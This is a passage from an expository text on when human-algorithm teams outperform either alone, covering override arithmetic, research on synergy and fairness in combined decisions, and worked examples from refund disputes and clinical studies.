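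A reviewer and an algorithm have only two votes, so there is no majority when they disagree. Suppose the reviewer is right 70 per cent of the time and the algorithm 80 per cent, again with independent errors. Out of 1,000 refund disputes, we would expect:

| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 560 | 140 |
| Reviewer wrong | 240 | 60 |

If the company keeps every answer on which the reviewer and the algorithm agree, it gets 560 disputes right and 60 wrong. The two disagree on the other 380, or 38 per cent, with one favouring a refund and the other a refusal. If the company tossed a coin for these, it would get 190 right on average, for a total of 750, halfway between the reviewer's 700 and the algorithm's 800. To beat the algorithm, it must settle more than 240 of the 380 correctly, or about 63 per cent. If it settled them all correctly, its total would be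 940.

Campagner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the pair keeps the answers on which both agree, and the algorithm is more accurate on average, then the combination achieves synergy exactly when the person's overrides are right more often than they are wrong, because each right override adds one correct decision to the algorithm's total and each wrong one takes one away. In the table, the reviewer is right in 140 of the 380 disagreements, or 37 per cent, so overriding the algorithm at random would make the results worse. To improve them, the reviewer has to recognise which disagreements they are right about.

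Reviewers can sometimes tell when the algorithm is wrong because they have information it lacks. Researchers call these "broken leg" cases, after an example by the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can predict better. The wrong house number in the carrier's photograph is the same kind of information. Suppose the reviewer overrides the algorithm in 40 of the disagreements because of such facts and is right in 36 of them, so that the company now gets 832 disputes right.

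But the reviewer's judgement is also noisy. Suppose they override the algorithm in another 100 disagreements because the buyer's letter sounds sincere, which has nothing to do with who is right. Of the 340 remaining disagreements, the reviewer is right in 104, so about 31 of the 100 extra overrides will be right and 69 wrong. The total falls to 794, slightly below the algorithm alone. The company would have done better without this reviewer, even though they have valuable information. The algorithm's advantage here is that it gives the tracking record the same weight however sincere the letter sounds.

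The two sides might add more than information and consistency. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also mentions different objectives, different models of the world and different kinds of output. Anyone who expects synergy should be able to name its source.

### Overrides in seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues tested their conditions on seven clinical studies. In each, doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The AI's answers were simulated in five of the studies. The combined decisions beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone in three studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the doctors were wrong more often than right when they kept their own answer when it differed from the AI's.

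In a study of knee scans, radiologists alone were right 76 per cent of the time, the AI alone 80 per cent and the two together 77 per cent. When the AI disagreed with them and they kept their own answer, the radiologists were right 202 times out of 440. In a study of bowel lesions, specialists alone were right 77 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 80 per cent. When these specialists kept their own answer despite the AI disagreeing, they were right 954 times out of 1,205.

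Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it. But their own counts seem to show that the doctors overrode the AI too often. In the knee study, the radiologists gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 21 times, but kept a wrong answer 238 times when the AI had the right one. The other three failures show the same pattern. The doctors may have overridden the AI because they had committed to a diagnosis before seeing its answer.

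### When both make the same mistakes

In a dispute, the reviewer's mistakes and the algorithm's are probably not independent. If both rely on the word "delivered" in the carrier's record, they will be wrong about the same parcels. An algorithm that learned from reviewers' past decisions probably learned some of their mistakes too. In the extreme case, the reviewer is also wrong in all 200 disputes that the algorithm gets wrong, so the pair can get at most 800 right by choosing between their two answers. The useful figure is therefore the share of the algorithm's mistakes that the reviewer would have avoided, and the two accuracy rates alone are not enough to work it out.

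Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue that once two deciders' errors overlap beyond a certain point, no rule for combining their answers and confidence levels can outperform both of them. The derivation relies on approximations, so the exact threshold is less certain than the general point. It also doesn't cover discussion, which may lead the two deciders to an answer neither started with.

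### When the two are good at different cases

Even without knowing anything special about a particular case, a reviewer can often recognise the kind of case in which the algorithm tends to fail. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, built a model of this. They divide cases into types, so that on each type the person has one average loss and the algorithm has another. Loss can be any measure of error, such as the share of wrong refunds. Let pᵢ be the share of cases that belong to type i, hᵢ the person's loss on that type and aᵢ the algorithm's. The combined loss on type i is then

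cᵢ = (1 − wᵢ) × aᵢ + wᵢ × hᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight on the person, between 0 and 1. For a refund decision, one can think of wᵢ as the share of disputes of that type in which the company follows the reviewer.

In their example, doctors rate the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and the loss is the number of grades by which the rating is off. Doctors alone are off by 0.75 grades on average, and the algorithm alone by 0.50. The patients are split evenly between two types of case.

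| | Case type | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Weight on doctor | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misplaced weight** | 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| | 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| **Well-placed weight** | 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| | 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| **Well-placed weight, bigger differences** | 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
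| | 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

With misplaced weight, doctors trust themselves on the patients they judge badly and the algorithm on the patients it judges badly. The loss is 0.79, which is worse than either alone. With well-placed weight, the loss drops to 0.53, which is augmentation but not synergy. The doctors mostly follow the better side, but they don't give it enough weight. If they had put 90 per cent of the weight on the better side for each type of patient, the loss would have been 0.465, and the combination would have beaten the algorithm.

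The last three rows use the same well-placed weights, but the doctor and the algorithm each vary more between the two case types. Their averages are the same as before, but the combined loss falls to 0.45. So two companies could have equally accurate reviewers and equally accurate algorithms, but only one of them would gain from combining its reviewers with its algorithm.

A combined decision can beat both the doctor and the algorithm even when they find the same type of case harder. In another of Donahue and colleagues' examples, the doctor's losses are 1.48 on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47. With the same weights, the combined loss is again 0.45. Whether combining helps depends on how much better one side is than the other on each type.

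### When synergy is impossible

Let H and A be the average losses of the person and the algorithm, and suppose the algorithm is at least as good on average. Subtracting A from the combined loss shows that the combination beats the algorithm only if

Σ pᵢ × wᵢ × (hᵢ − aᵢ) < 0

If the algorithm is at least as good as the person on every type of case, none of the terms is negative, so the sum can't be negative either. Adding the person can then at best leave the result unchanged, which requires giving them no weight on the types of case where they do worse. Likewise, an algorithm that is no better than the person on any type of case can't help the person in this model.

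Synergy is also impossible if the person's judgement gets the same weight in every type of dispute. The combined loss is then a fixed weighted average of H and A, so it lies between them. For example, a reviewer who follows the algorithm in half of the disputes of each type can't achieve synergy, even if the reviewer and the algorithm have very different strengths.

For everything in between, Donahue and colleagues give an exact condition. In a slightly simplified form, it is

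(H − A) × E[w] < Cov(w, a − h)

E[w] is the average weight on the person. Cov is covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is positive if the person tends to get more weight on the types where the algorithm does worse than the person. The left side is the accuracy lost by giving weight to a decider who is less accurate on average, and the right side is the accuracy gained by giving them more of that weight on the types where they do better than the algorithm.

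In the medical example, the left side is always 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. The right side is −0.16 with misplaced weight, 0.10 with well-placed weight, and 0.175 with well-placed weight and bigger differences. Only the last exceeds 0.125, and the combination beats the algorithm by the difference, 0.05. If the person and the algorithm are equally accurate on average, the left side is zero, and any tendency to put the weight in the right places is enough for the combination to beat both. The more accurate the algorithm is relative to the person, the better the person must be at choosing when to depart from it. Even when the condition holds, at least one type of case does no better than it would with the person alone, which matters for fairness.

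A company could apply this before any trial. It would take a sample of disputes with expert labels, sort them by type, such as missing parcels, faulty goods and double charges, and work out the human and algorithm error rates for each type. The average of the lower rate for each type, weighted by how common the types are, is the lowest error rate the model allows for a combination. In the medical example, it is 0.425 with the smaller differences between types and 0.275 with the bigger ones. If the figure is barely below the algorithm's error rate, the company has little to gain from a combination. With small samples, the company should check the figure on fresh cases, because some of the lower rates may be low by chance.

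### What the model assumes

Donahue and colleagues assume that, on each case type, the combined loss lies between the person's loss and the algorithm's. This fits a reviewer who picks one of the two answers without knowing, within a type, which is right. A reviewer who notices the house number has some evidence about which is right, but disputes with a visibly wrong house number can be made a separate type, since the model allows any number of types.

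The majority vote of three reviewers doesn't fit the assumption. Each reviewer is wrong 20 per cent of the time, but the majority is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time, even if all the cases are of one type. Two deciders can also do better together than either does alone if they estimate an amount. Suppose an arbitrator and a language model each estimate a builder's losses, and their errors are independent and as often too high as too low. On every type of case, the average squared error is 1.0 for the model and 1.5 for the arbitrator. The simple average of their estimates has an average squared error of (1.0 + 1.5) / 4, or 0.625, because their errors partly cancel. The arbitrator therefore improves the result despite being worse on every type of case. The rule that a side which is worse everywhere can't help applies to choosing between two answers, but not always to averaging two amounts.

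In individual cases, the combined decision can also be worse than both its parts. In one of Campagner and colleagues' clinical studies, on spinal X-rays, doctors changed their answer 26 times after the AI had confirmed it. They were wrong in 16 of those cases. Overall, doctors using the AI still did better than either the doctors or the AI alone, because the doctors handled most of their disagreements with the AI well.

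The model also assumes that the combined loss depends only on the two loss rates. If, on each of two types, the reviewer is wrong 3 per cent of the time and the algorithm 5 per cent, the combined loss must be the same for both types. In practice a reviewer might follow the algorithm more on one type, perhaps because the screen displays the algorithm's figure more prominently. The company would then have to measure the weights, because it couldn't predict them from error rates. The covariance condition would still hold with the measured weights.

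### Why no fixed rule is safe

The company could use a formula to combine the two judgements, rather than relying on the reviewer to know when to trust the algorithm. The reviewer and the algorithm would each give a probability that the buyer is right, and the formula would turn the two numbers into a decision, for example by averaging them or following whichever is further from 50 per cent. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that even when both probabilities are trustworthy, any such formula can be less accurate than the worse of the two alone, unless it essentially always follows the same one.

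A reviewer is trustworthy here if they are calibrated, meaning that the buyer is right in 80 per cent of the disputes where they say 80 per cent, and likewise for every other number. On their own, each decider grants the refund whenever they put the probability that the buyer is right above one half. A combining rule is reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate decider, whatever the mix of cases, which is a much weaker requirement than synergy. By the theorem, every reliable rule in effect always follows the same decider, so any rule that really combines the two will do worse than both for some mix of cases.

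The averaging rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a company has these 100 disputes, some of which have the same pairs of estimates as the earlier averaging example (80 and 30, and 60 and 30):

| Disputes | True answer | Reviewer | Algorithm | Average | Decision by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Refuse | 80% | 30% | 55% | Refund (wrong) |
| 56 | Refund | 80% | 100% | 90% | Refund |
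| 6 | Refund | 100% | 30% | 65% | Refund |
| 6 | Refund | 60% | 30% | 45% | Refuse (wrong) |
| 4 | Refuse | 60% | 0% | 30% | Refuse |
| 14 | Refuse | 0% | 30% | 15% | Refuse |

The reviewer and the algorithm are both calibrated, meaning that their estimates of the buyer's chance of being right match how often the buyer is right. The reviewer estimates that chance at 80 per cent in 70 of the 100 disputes, and the buyer is right in 56 of them. The algorithm estimates it at 30 per cent in 40 disputes, and the buyer is right in 12. The reviewer alone would decide 82 of the 100 disputes correctly and the algorithm alone 88, but averaging their estimates would get only 80 right.

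Calibration describes each decider separately. When the reviewer gives the buyer an 80 per cent chance of being right, the buyer is right in 80 per cent of those disputes overall, but in none of the ones where the algorithm gives 30 per cent, and this can't be worked out from either figure.

The proof builds such a mix for any rule that sometimes contradicts each decider. The first three rows start from the pair 80 and 30, for which the rule contradicts the algorithm. In the first row the contradiction is always a mistake, and the next two rows add just enough other cases to keep both deciders calibrated. Across these three rows, the average makes as many mistakes as the reviewer and more than the algorithm. The last three rows do the same for 60 and 30, where the rule contradicts the reviewer, and there the average makes as many mistakes as the algorithm and more than the reviewer. Over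 all six rows, the average therefore makes more mistakes than either decider.

The one exception is when a calibrated decider gives a probability of exactly 100 or 0 per cent, because they are then always right. A company can therefore safely let the algorithm decide and have a calibrated reviewer override it only when certain, for example because a photograph shows the wrong house. This guarantee does not hold if the reviewer is only 95 per cent sure. Real reviewers are also sometimes certain but wrong, so in practice the arrangement is safer than averaging but not perfectly safe.

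The table is contrived, because when the algorithm's estimate is 30 per cent, a reviewer's 60 is stronger evidence for the buyer than a reviewer's 80, which would be odd in real life. The theorem shows only that bad mixes are possible, so they may still be rare. It also covers only yes-or-no decisions scored as right or wrong. If the deciders instead estimate a probability and are scored by squared error, their average is never worse than the worst decider.

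Peng and colleagues describe two ways to do better. One is independence, which makes Condorcet's majority work, but nobody can guarantee it when a person and an algorithm judge the same file. The other is to learn from joint data, meaning past cases that show both predictions and the right answer. With enough disputes like those in the table, a company would learn that 80 and 30 together mean "refuse", while 60 and 30 together mean "refund". Peng and colleagues also mention a method by Alur and colleagues that looks for cases one decider can't tell apart, where the other's prediction may still help.

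To collect joint data, a payment company would record the reviewer's own estimate before showing them the algorithm's, then have experts label the disputes. A company that always shows the algorithm's estimate first never collects the reviewer's independent view, so it can't learn when to give that view more weight.

### What pooled experiments show

These results describe what is possible, but meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, can show what usually happens. One is the 2024 study of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, described earlier. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers experiments with generative AI, such as language models, and shares almost no studies with the earlier one.

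| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effects | 370 | 1,955 |
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The figures are again in Hedges' g, which measures differences in standard deviations. Suppose unaided reviewers get 80 out of 100 disputes right on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A g of +0.53 would then mean that reviewers with AI get about 84 right. A g of −0.35 would mean that they get about 3 fewer right than either the reviewers or the AI alone, whichever is better. If the participants are all about equally good, the same g can mean a much smaller difference in the number of mistakes.

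The pattern held even though generative AI is far more capable than most of the systems in the 2024 analysis. People do better with AI than without it, but on average the stronger of the two would do better alone. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the −0.35 runs from −0.52 to −0.18. Without eight outlying experiments, the figure is −0.20, still clearly negative.

The result depends on whether people or the AI perform better alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. One of the experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, used the same set-up for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the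 AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The hotel review results are consistent with this. If the errors had been independent, people would have had to settle 69 per cent of the disagreements correctly to match the AI. The combined accuracy, also 69 per cent, implies that they settled about 60 per cent correctly. But part of the explanation may just be arithmetic. In nearly all these experiments the person made the final decision, so a person who was much less accurate than the AI had to give up most of their own answers when the two disagreed just to match it. The same effect appears in the covariance condition, whose left side grows with the gap in accuracy between the person and the AI.

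In the 2026 analysis, people also gained more from AI when the AI was the stronger of the two. This gain is augmentation, and it is consistent with the earlier finding about synergy, because a weak reviewer can improve a lot with help from a strong algorithm and still do worse than the algorithm alone.

### Dividing the task

If the person and the AI each do a separate part of the work, the person doesn't have to choose between their own judgement and the AI's. The 2024 analysis included only four effects from experiments that fixed such a division in advance. Their average was +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.87, so it could easily have been chance. The 2026 analysis found better results in experiments with some division of labour, whether the combination was compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI.

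This is encouraging for a payment company that wants its software to check tracking numbers while a reviewer judges the evidence. But Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Caution also makes sense because the finding on explanations changed. In 2024, whether the AI explained its answer made no significant difference, but in 2026 people gained more from AI that did.

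The type of task may also matter. In the 2024 analysis, combinations did worse than the better of their two parts when people chose from fixed options, but gained 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image. That gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Ruling on a refund is a choice between fixed options, while writing the reasons for an award is closer to creating a text, so a combination that does well at writing reasons may still do badly at choosing the winner.

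### How far to trust the averages

The biggest weakness of the 2026 update is that only 54 experiments tested the AI alone. The −0.35 figure is based only on the 171 effects from those experiments, out of 1,955 in total. The other experiments can't show whether the person added anything to the AI, and they may have involved different kinds of tasks.

The results also varied widely, and over 90 per cent of the variation between effects reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Some combinations may therefore work very well even though the average effect was −0.35. That average also combines measures of speed, accuracy and quality, which would not matter equally to a losing party. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, so the +0.53 may be too high.

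AI agents did nearly all the work of the update, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step and had a model from another company check further samples. That model's decisions matched 90 per cent of those on which abstracts to keep and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and it found no errors in the numbers extracted from the 30 papers it checked. These checks are reassuring, though small. Papers the agents may have missed seem a bigger worry than errors in the extracted numbers.

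Neither analysis is specifically about disputes. The 2026 search started partly from existing reviews on education, programming, creative work, medicine and productivity. Many participants in these experiments were not experts, and few had as much practice at the task as a judge or an arbitrator has. A company that wants to know about its own reviewers still needs to run its own comparison, but it shouldn't assume that a reviewer and an algorithm together will do better than either does alone.

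### What happens as models improve

Better models raise the chance of augmentation and lower the chance of synergy. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows how this happens by modelling a person who combines their own evidence with an AI's advice. The person and the AI draw on a common pool of clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. People tend to treat the AI's advice as independent evidence even when it isn't, a mistake that economists call correlation neglect. For example, a reviewer who has read "delivered" in the tracking record, and then sees that the algorithm gives the buyer 30 per cent, may think that two independent sources agree, even though the 30 per cent comes mostly from the same record.

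*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models how this double counting affects estimates of a quantity, such as an amount of damages. In its main illustration, the person's own evidence is as precise as what everyone knew beforehand, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. If the overlap is 45 per cent, the person and the AI together do best until the AI's evidence is about 1.5 times as precise as the person's, after which the AI does best alone. If the overlap is 67 per cent, the pair does best only when the AI's evidence is between about 0.7 and 1.1 times as precise as the person's. Below that range, the AI makes the person's estimates worse. If the overlap is above 75 per cent, the pair never does best.

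In this model, if people could weigh the advice perfectly, the pair would always beat the AI alone as long as the person had some useful information that the AI lacked. Adding a person eventually makes decisions worse than the AI's alone because of double counting, and training or a better display could postpone that point. For example, a display could separate what is new in the algorithm's assessment from what the reviewer has already read.

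Models are also gaining access to information that only people used to have. A language model that can read images might well detect the wrong house number in the 60-dollar case. A model could also use a witness's testimony at a hearing, or a buyer's explanation on the telephone, once someone records it. The next software update may therefore remove any advantage a reviewer has from extra information, and the company would have to measure it again.

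In some tasks, human review seems to have little room to improve on the algorithm. In the car accident experiment described earlier, GPT-5 always gave the legally expected answer. By that measure, any change a judge made to GPT-5's answers would have made them worse. But that may not be the right measure, as the dispute over the damages cap showed.

If a model is better than the person on every type of case, and the process chooses between their two answers, the reason for keeping a human decider must be something other than accuracy. But a type can be as narrow as disputes with a misleading photograph, and a reviewer who is better only on those can still improve the combined result if they leave the other disputes alone. The average error rate can also hide the mistakes people care about most. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it may be worth keeping people in high-stakes decisions,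 such as bail, if they prevent rare but very harmful mistakes, even when the AI is more accurate on average. This is still an argument about results, with errors weighted by the harm they do, and it would require evidence that people do catch those mistakes.

A company may also involve human reviewers for reasons other than accuracy. The law may require a human judge, or the parties may want a person to hear them and answer for the decision. These can be good reasons, and the company can work out how many extra errors result. Suppose that, in every type of dispute, the model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the reviewers 15 per cent, and the company follows the reviewer in a fifth of cases. The combined error rate is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15, or 7 per cent. For every 1,000 disputes, 20 more people lose a case they should have won than if the company had always followed the model.

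## Working out which parties gain and which lose

A combined decision can be better on average than the person's or the algorithm's alone and still be worse for some parties. In the medical example with the bigger differences between case types, the combination did better on average than both the doctor and the algorithm. Compared with the doctor alone, it cut the loss from 1.15 to 0.44 grades for type 1 patients but raised it from 0.35 to 0.46 for type 2.

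### Some type of case always misses out

Donahue and colleagues prove that whenever there is synergy in their model, at least one type of case does no better than it would with the person alone. If every type did better, the algorithm would have to be better than the person on every type, because the combined loss on each type lies between the person's and the algorithm's. But the model rules out synergy when the algorithm is better on every type.

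If the combination does no better than the person on a type of case, it nearly always does worse. The exception is when it always follows the person on that type, so its loss stays the same. A payment company whose reviewers are better than the algorithm at disputes over faulty goods can aim for this by hiding the algorithm's figure in those disputes and showing it in the rest.

Synergy also requires uneven error rates. Call the difference between a decider's highest and lowest loss on any case type its gap. If the algorithm is at least as accurate as the person on average, synergy requires

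(A − C) + (H − A) × E[w] < algorithm's gap + person's gap

where C is the combined average loss and the other letters have the same meaning as before. If the person and the algorithm each had the same loss on every type, the right side would be zero and synergy would be impossible. In the medical example, the left side is 0.175 and the right side 1.4, so the condition is easy to meet.

Evening out an algorithm's losses can make the combined process less fair. If developers retrain the medical algorithm so that its loss is 0.50 on both types, and doctors keep giving it the same weights, the combined losses become 0.66 and 0.39. The average rises from 0.45 to about 0.53, which is worse than the algorithm alone, and the gap between the two types grows from about 0.02 to about 0.28. This happens because the old algorithm, though uneven, did well on the type that doctors judged poorly.

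A combination can also be more uneven than both its parts. Donahue and colleagues give an example with three equally common case types:

| Case type | Person | Algorithm | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.255 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gap | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.845 |

Combining the person and the algorithm produces synergy, because the average loss of 0.40 is lower than for either alone. But the algorithm is better than the person on types 1 and 2. Giving the person some weight adds 0.045 to the loss on type 1, where decisions are already worst, and only 0.03 on type 2, where they are best.

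A simple check on the two types where the combination does worst and best can rule out a combined gap wider than both separate gaps. The gap can't be that wide if the person is better than the algorithm on one of these types and the algorithm is better on the other. For example, if the algorithm is weaker than the person on the worst type and stronger on the best, the combined loss is at most the algorithm's on the worst type and at least the algorithm's on the best. The combined gap is therefore no wider than the algorithm's.

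### From case types to groups of people

People who worry about fairness usually have in mind groups such as women, older people or small businesses, and each group brings a mixture of case types. Whether a group gains depends on its mixture. With the medical losses above, groups with different shares of type 1 cases would fare as follows:

| Share of type 1 cases in the group | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Together |
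|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

A group whose cases are split evenly between the two types gains 0.30 compared with the doctor alone. A group loses only if fewer than about 13 per cent of its cases are type 1. If 30 per cent of men's cases and 70 per cent of women's are type 1, both men and women gain on average, although every type 2 patient can expect a slightly worse assessment than before. The difference between men and women also falls, from 0.32 with the doctor alone to about 0.01.

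The proof shows that some case type misses out, but whether a social group also does depends on how the case types are spread across the groups, which has to be measured. Groups with more than about 59 per cent of type 1 cases, such as the women in this example, would do better if the algorithm decided alone.

This assumes that a man and a woman with the same type of case get the same treatment. If doctors trust the algorithm more when the patient is a woman, both the weights and the losses differ within a type.

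### The same advice, used differently

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested whether people use a risk score in the same way for Black and white defendants. They built a score from US court records, using age, type of offence, earlier failures to appear, and numbers of prior arrests and convictions, but not race or gender. They then recruited 554 people online, without selecting for legal experience, and asked each to estimate how likely 25 defendants were to miss court or be arrested if released. Everyone read short profiles that included race and gender, and a randomly chosen group also saw the score. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew whether each one had then missed court or been arrested.

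Each risk estimate earned a reward of 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. An estimate of 30 per cent for a defendant who complied would earn 0.91.

| Who made the estimate | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

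People did better with the advice than without it, but still worse than the score alone. The advice closed about 59 per cent of the gap between people's average reward and the score's, for Black and white defendants alike. Even with the advice, the false positive rate was 18.3 per cent for Black defendants and 9.0 per cent for white defendants.

People also used the score differently for Black and white defendants. When the score was lower than the average estimate of people who hadn't seen it, those who had seen it moved about 60 per cent of the way towards it for both races. When it was higher, they moved 68 per cent of the way for Black defendants and 54 per cent for white defendants. They set the risk above the score in 30 per cent of predictions about Black defendants and 22 per cent of those about white defendants.

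The effect on the estimates was small. When the score was higher, it raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference is statistically significant if every prediction is counted separately, but many predictions concerned the same defendants, so that test probably overstates the certainty.

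Race didn't significantly predict how far people departed from the score once Green and Chen took other characteristics into account. People raised the risk estimate for defendants with more arrests and convictions, and Black defendants had more of both on average. The score already included those facts, so people counted them twice. Similarly, if an algorithm has lowered a buyer's estimated chance of winning a payment dispute because of many past refund requests, a reviewer who sees those requests in the file could lower it again.

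The participants were lay people making forecasts rather than decisions, so judges may not behave the same way. But there are signs that judges might also use advice unevenly. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) asked 340 US judges to sentence fictional defendants. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges less likely to incarcerate a relatively affluent defendant and harsher towards a relatively poor one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges in Virginia also departed from a sentencing tool differently depending on the defendant's race.

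### Hiding gender or race from the algorithm

A common safeguard is to keep protected attributes, such as gender and race, out of the algorithm. If the algorithm decides alone, two people who differ only in gender get the same result. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, show that this safeguard may fail when a human decides with the algorithm's help, because the human still knows each person's gender and may have wrong beliefs about what it implies.

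Suppose a reviewer believes that, with the same record, men's refund claims are valid 60 per cent of the time and women's 40 per cent. In truth both figures are 50. An algorithm that ignores gender reports 50 per cent for claims with this record. The reviewer takes this as the average of men and women, which is what they already believed, and goes on using 60 and 40. If the algorithm instead reports 50 per cent for women with this record, the figure contradicts the reviewer's belief, and a reasonable reviewer will move towards it. In a simple version of the model, the gap that remains is

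(δ + k × Δ) / (1 + k)

where δ is the gap the reviewer believed in, Δ is the true gap, and k is the weight of the algorithm's figure relative to the reviewer's own belief. The weight grows with the number of past cases behind the figure. With δ = 20 points, Δ = 0 and k = 3, the gap shrinks to 5 points. With the figure that ignores gender, it stays at 20.

In this example, both algorithms show the reviewer the same figure, 50 per cent. The only difference is whether the reviewer knows that the figure is specific to women, so how it is labelled could matter as much as the figure itself.

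The result depends on the reviewer being mistaken about the facts and willing to learn. A figure for women won't help if the reviewer dislikes women or if the algorithm was trained on biased decisions. The law may also forbid using the attribute. If there is a real gap, showing it to the reviewer will preserve it.

Gillis and her colleagues also ran an experiment, with results they call preliminary, in which 1,241 people guessed how earlier test-takers had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, and an average score either for men and women together or for the test-taker's gender alone. Women had done better on average, but participants who saw the combined average guessed that women had done worse. The difference between guesses for men and for women disappeared when participants saw the separate averages.

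The theory is about men and women who are otherwise alike, so this result supports it less than it appears to. When the researchers balanced the profiles for age and education, people who saw the mixed average rated men and women about equally. Seeing separate averages made them rate women higher, which widened the gap between otherwise similar people. The bias seems to have come from misjudging how education relates to maths scores among women, a mistake the model doesn't cover. The experiment is better evidence that leaving out gender can have unexpected effects than that including it makes decisions fairer.

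### Newer studies

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from child protection, where workers decide which reports of possible harm to investigate. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, found that giving workers an algorithm's score improved outcomes for children without changing the overall number of investigations. The algorithm helped reduce the high rate at which workers investigated Black children with low predicted risk. The workers guarded against the extra investigations of Hispanic and low-income children that the algorithm alone might have caused. The workers and the algorithm seem to have offset each other's disparities, although the researchers had to estimate what the algorithm would have done without the workers.

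In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) found a similar pattern in 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency. They divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women in the database by the rate for men, so that 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the AI's suggestions and 0.85 for those who looked at them first. It would have been 0.70 if the agency had simply contacted the AI's top candidates.

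But the recruiters chose when to look at the suggestions, often according to the industry and how hard the job was to fill, so the jobs where they looked may have differed from the others from the start. Most of the improvement came from candidates recruiters later found in their own searches. Among candidates they picked from the AI's list, the ratio was 0.79, slightly lower than without the AI. Equal contact rates also don't show whether recruiters overlooked qualified women more often than qualified men.

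Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* that AI advice made parole decisions by 48 lay people fairer, especially when the screen also showed how biased the AI was. The average difference in a participant's accuracy between Black and white candidates fell from 27 percentage points without AI to 17 with advice, and to 11 when the bias display was added.

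These figures are weak evidence, because participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with advice and 32 with the display. The researchers ignored the direction of each difference, so chance errors couldn't cancel out. Someone with no racial bias who is right 60 per cent of the time, about the accuracy in this experiment, would still be more accurate for one group than the other by luck. The gap would average about 27 percentage points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers wouldn't matter, but this calculation suggests that they could account for the whole improvement.

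### When one side appears often and the other once

In each of the studies above, the people affected were all in the same position, as defendants, families or candidates. A private dispute has two sides, and each mistake harms one side and benefits the other. Often one side is a company with hundreds of disputes a year (a "repeat player"), and the other is a person who will only ever have one.

Suppose a payment company has 1,000 disputes between buyers and a large shop. In 800 of them, the recorded facts are enough to decide the case. Reviewers get 20 per cent of these wrong, the algorithm 5 per cent and the two together 8 per cent, with the mistakes split evenly between the sides. In the other 200, the decisive fact is in the buyer's own evidence, such as a photograph or a letter from a neighbour. Reviewers get 15 per cent of these wrong, the algorithm 40 per cent and the two together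 25 per cent, and every mistake harms the buyer.

| Wrong decisions | Reviewers | Algorithm | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a buyer | 110 | 100 | 82 |
| Against the shop | 80 | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 190 | 120 | 114 |

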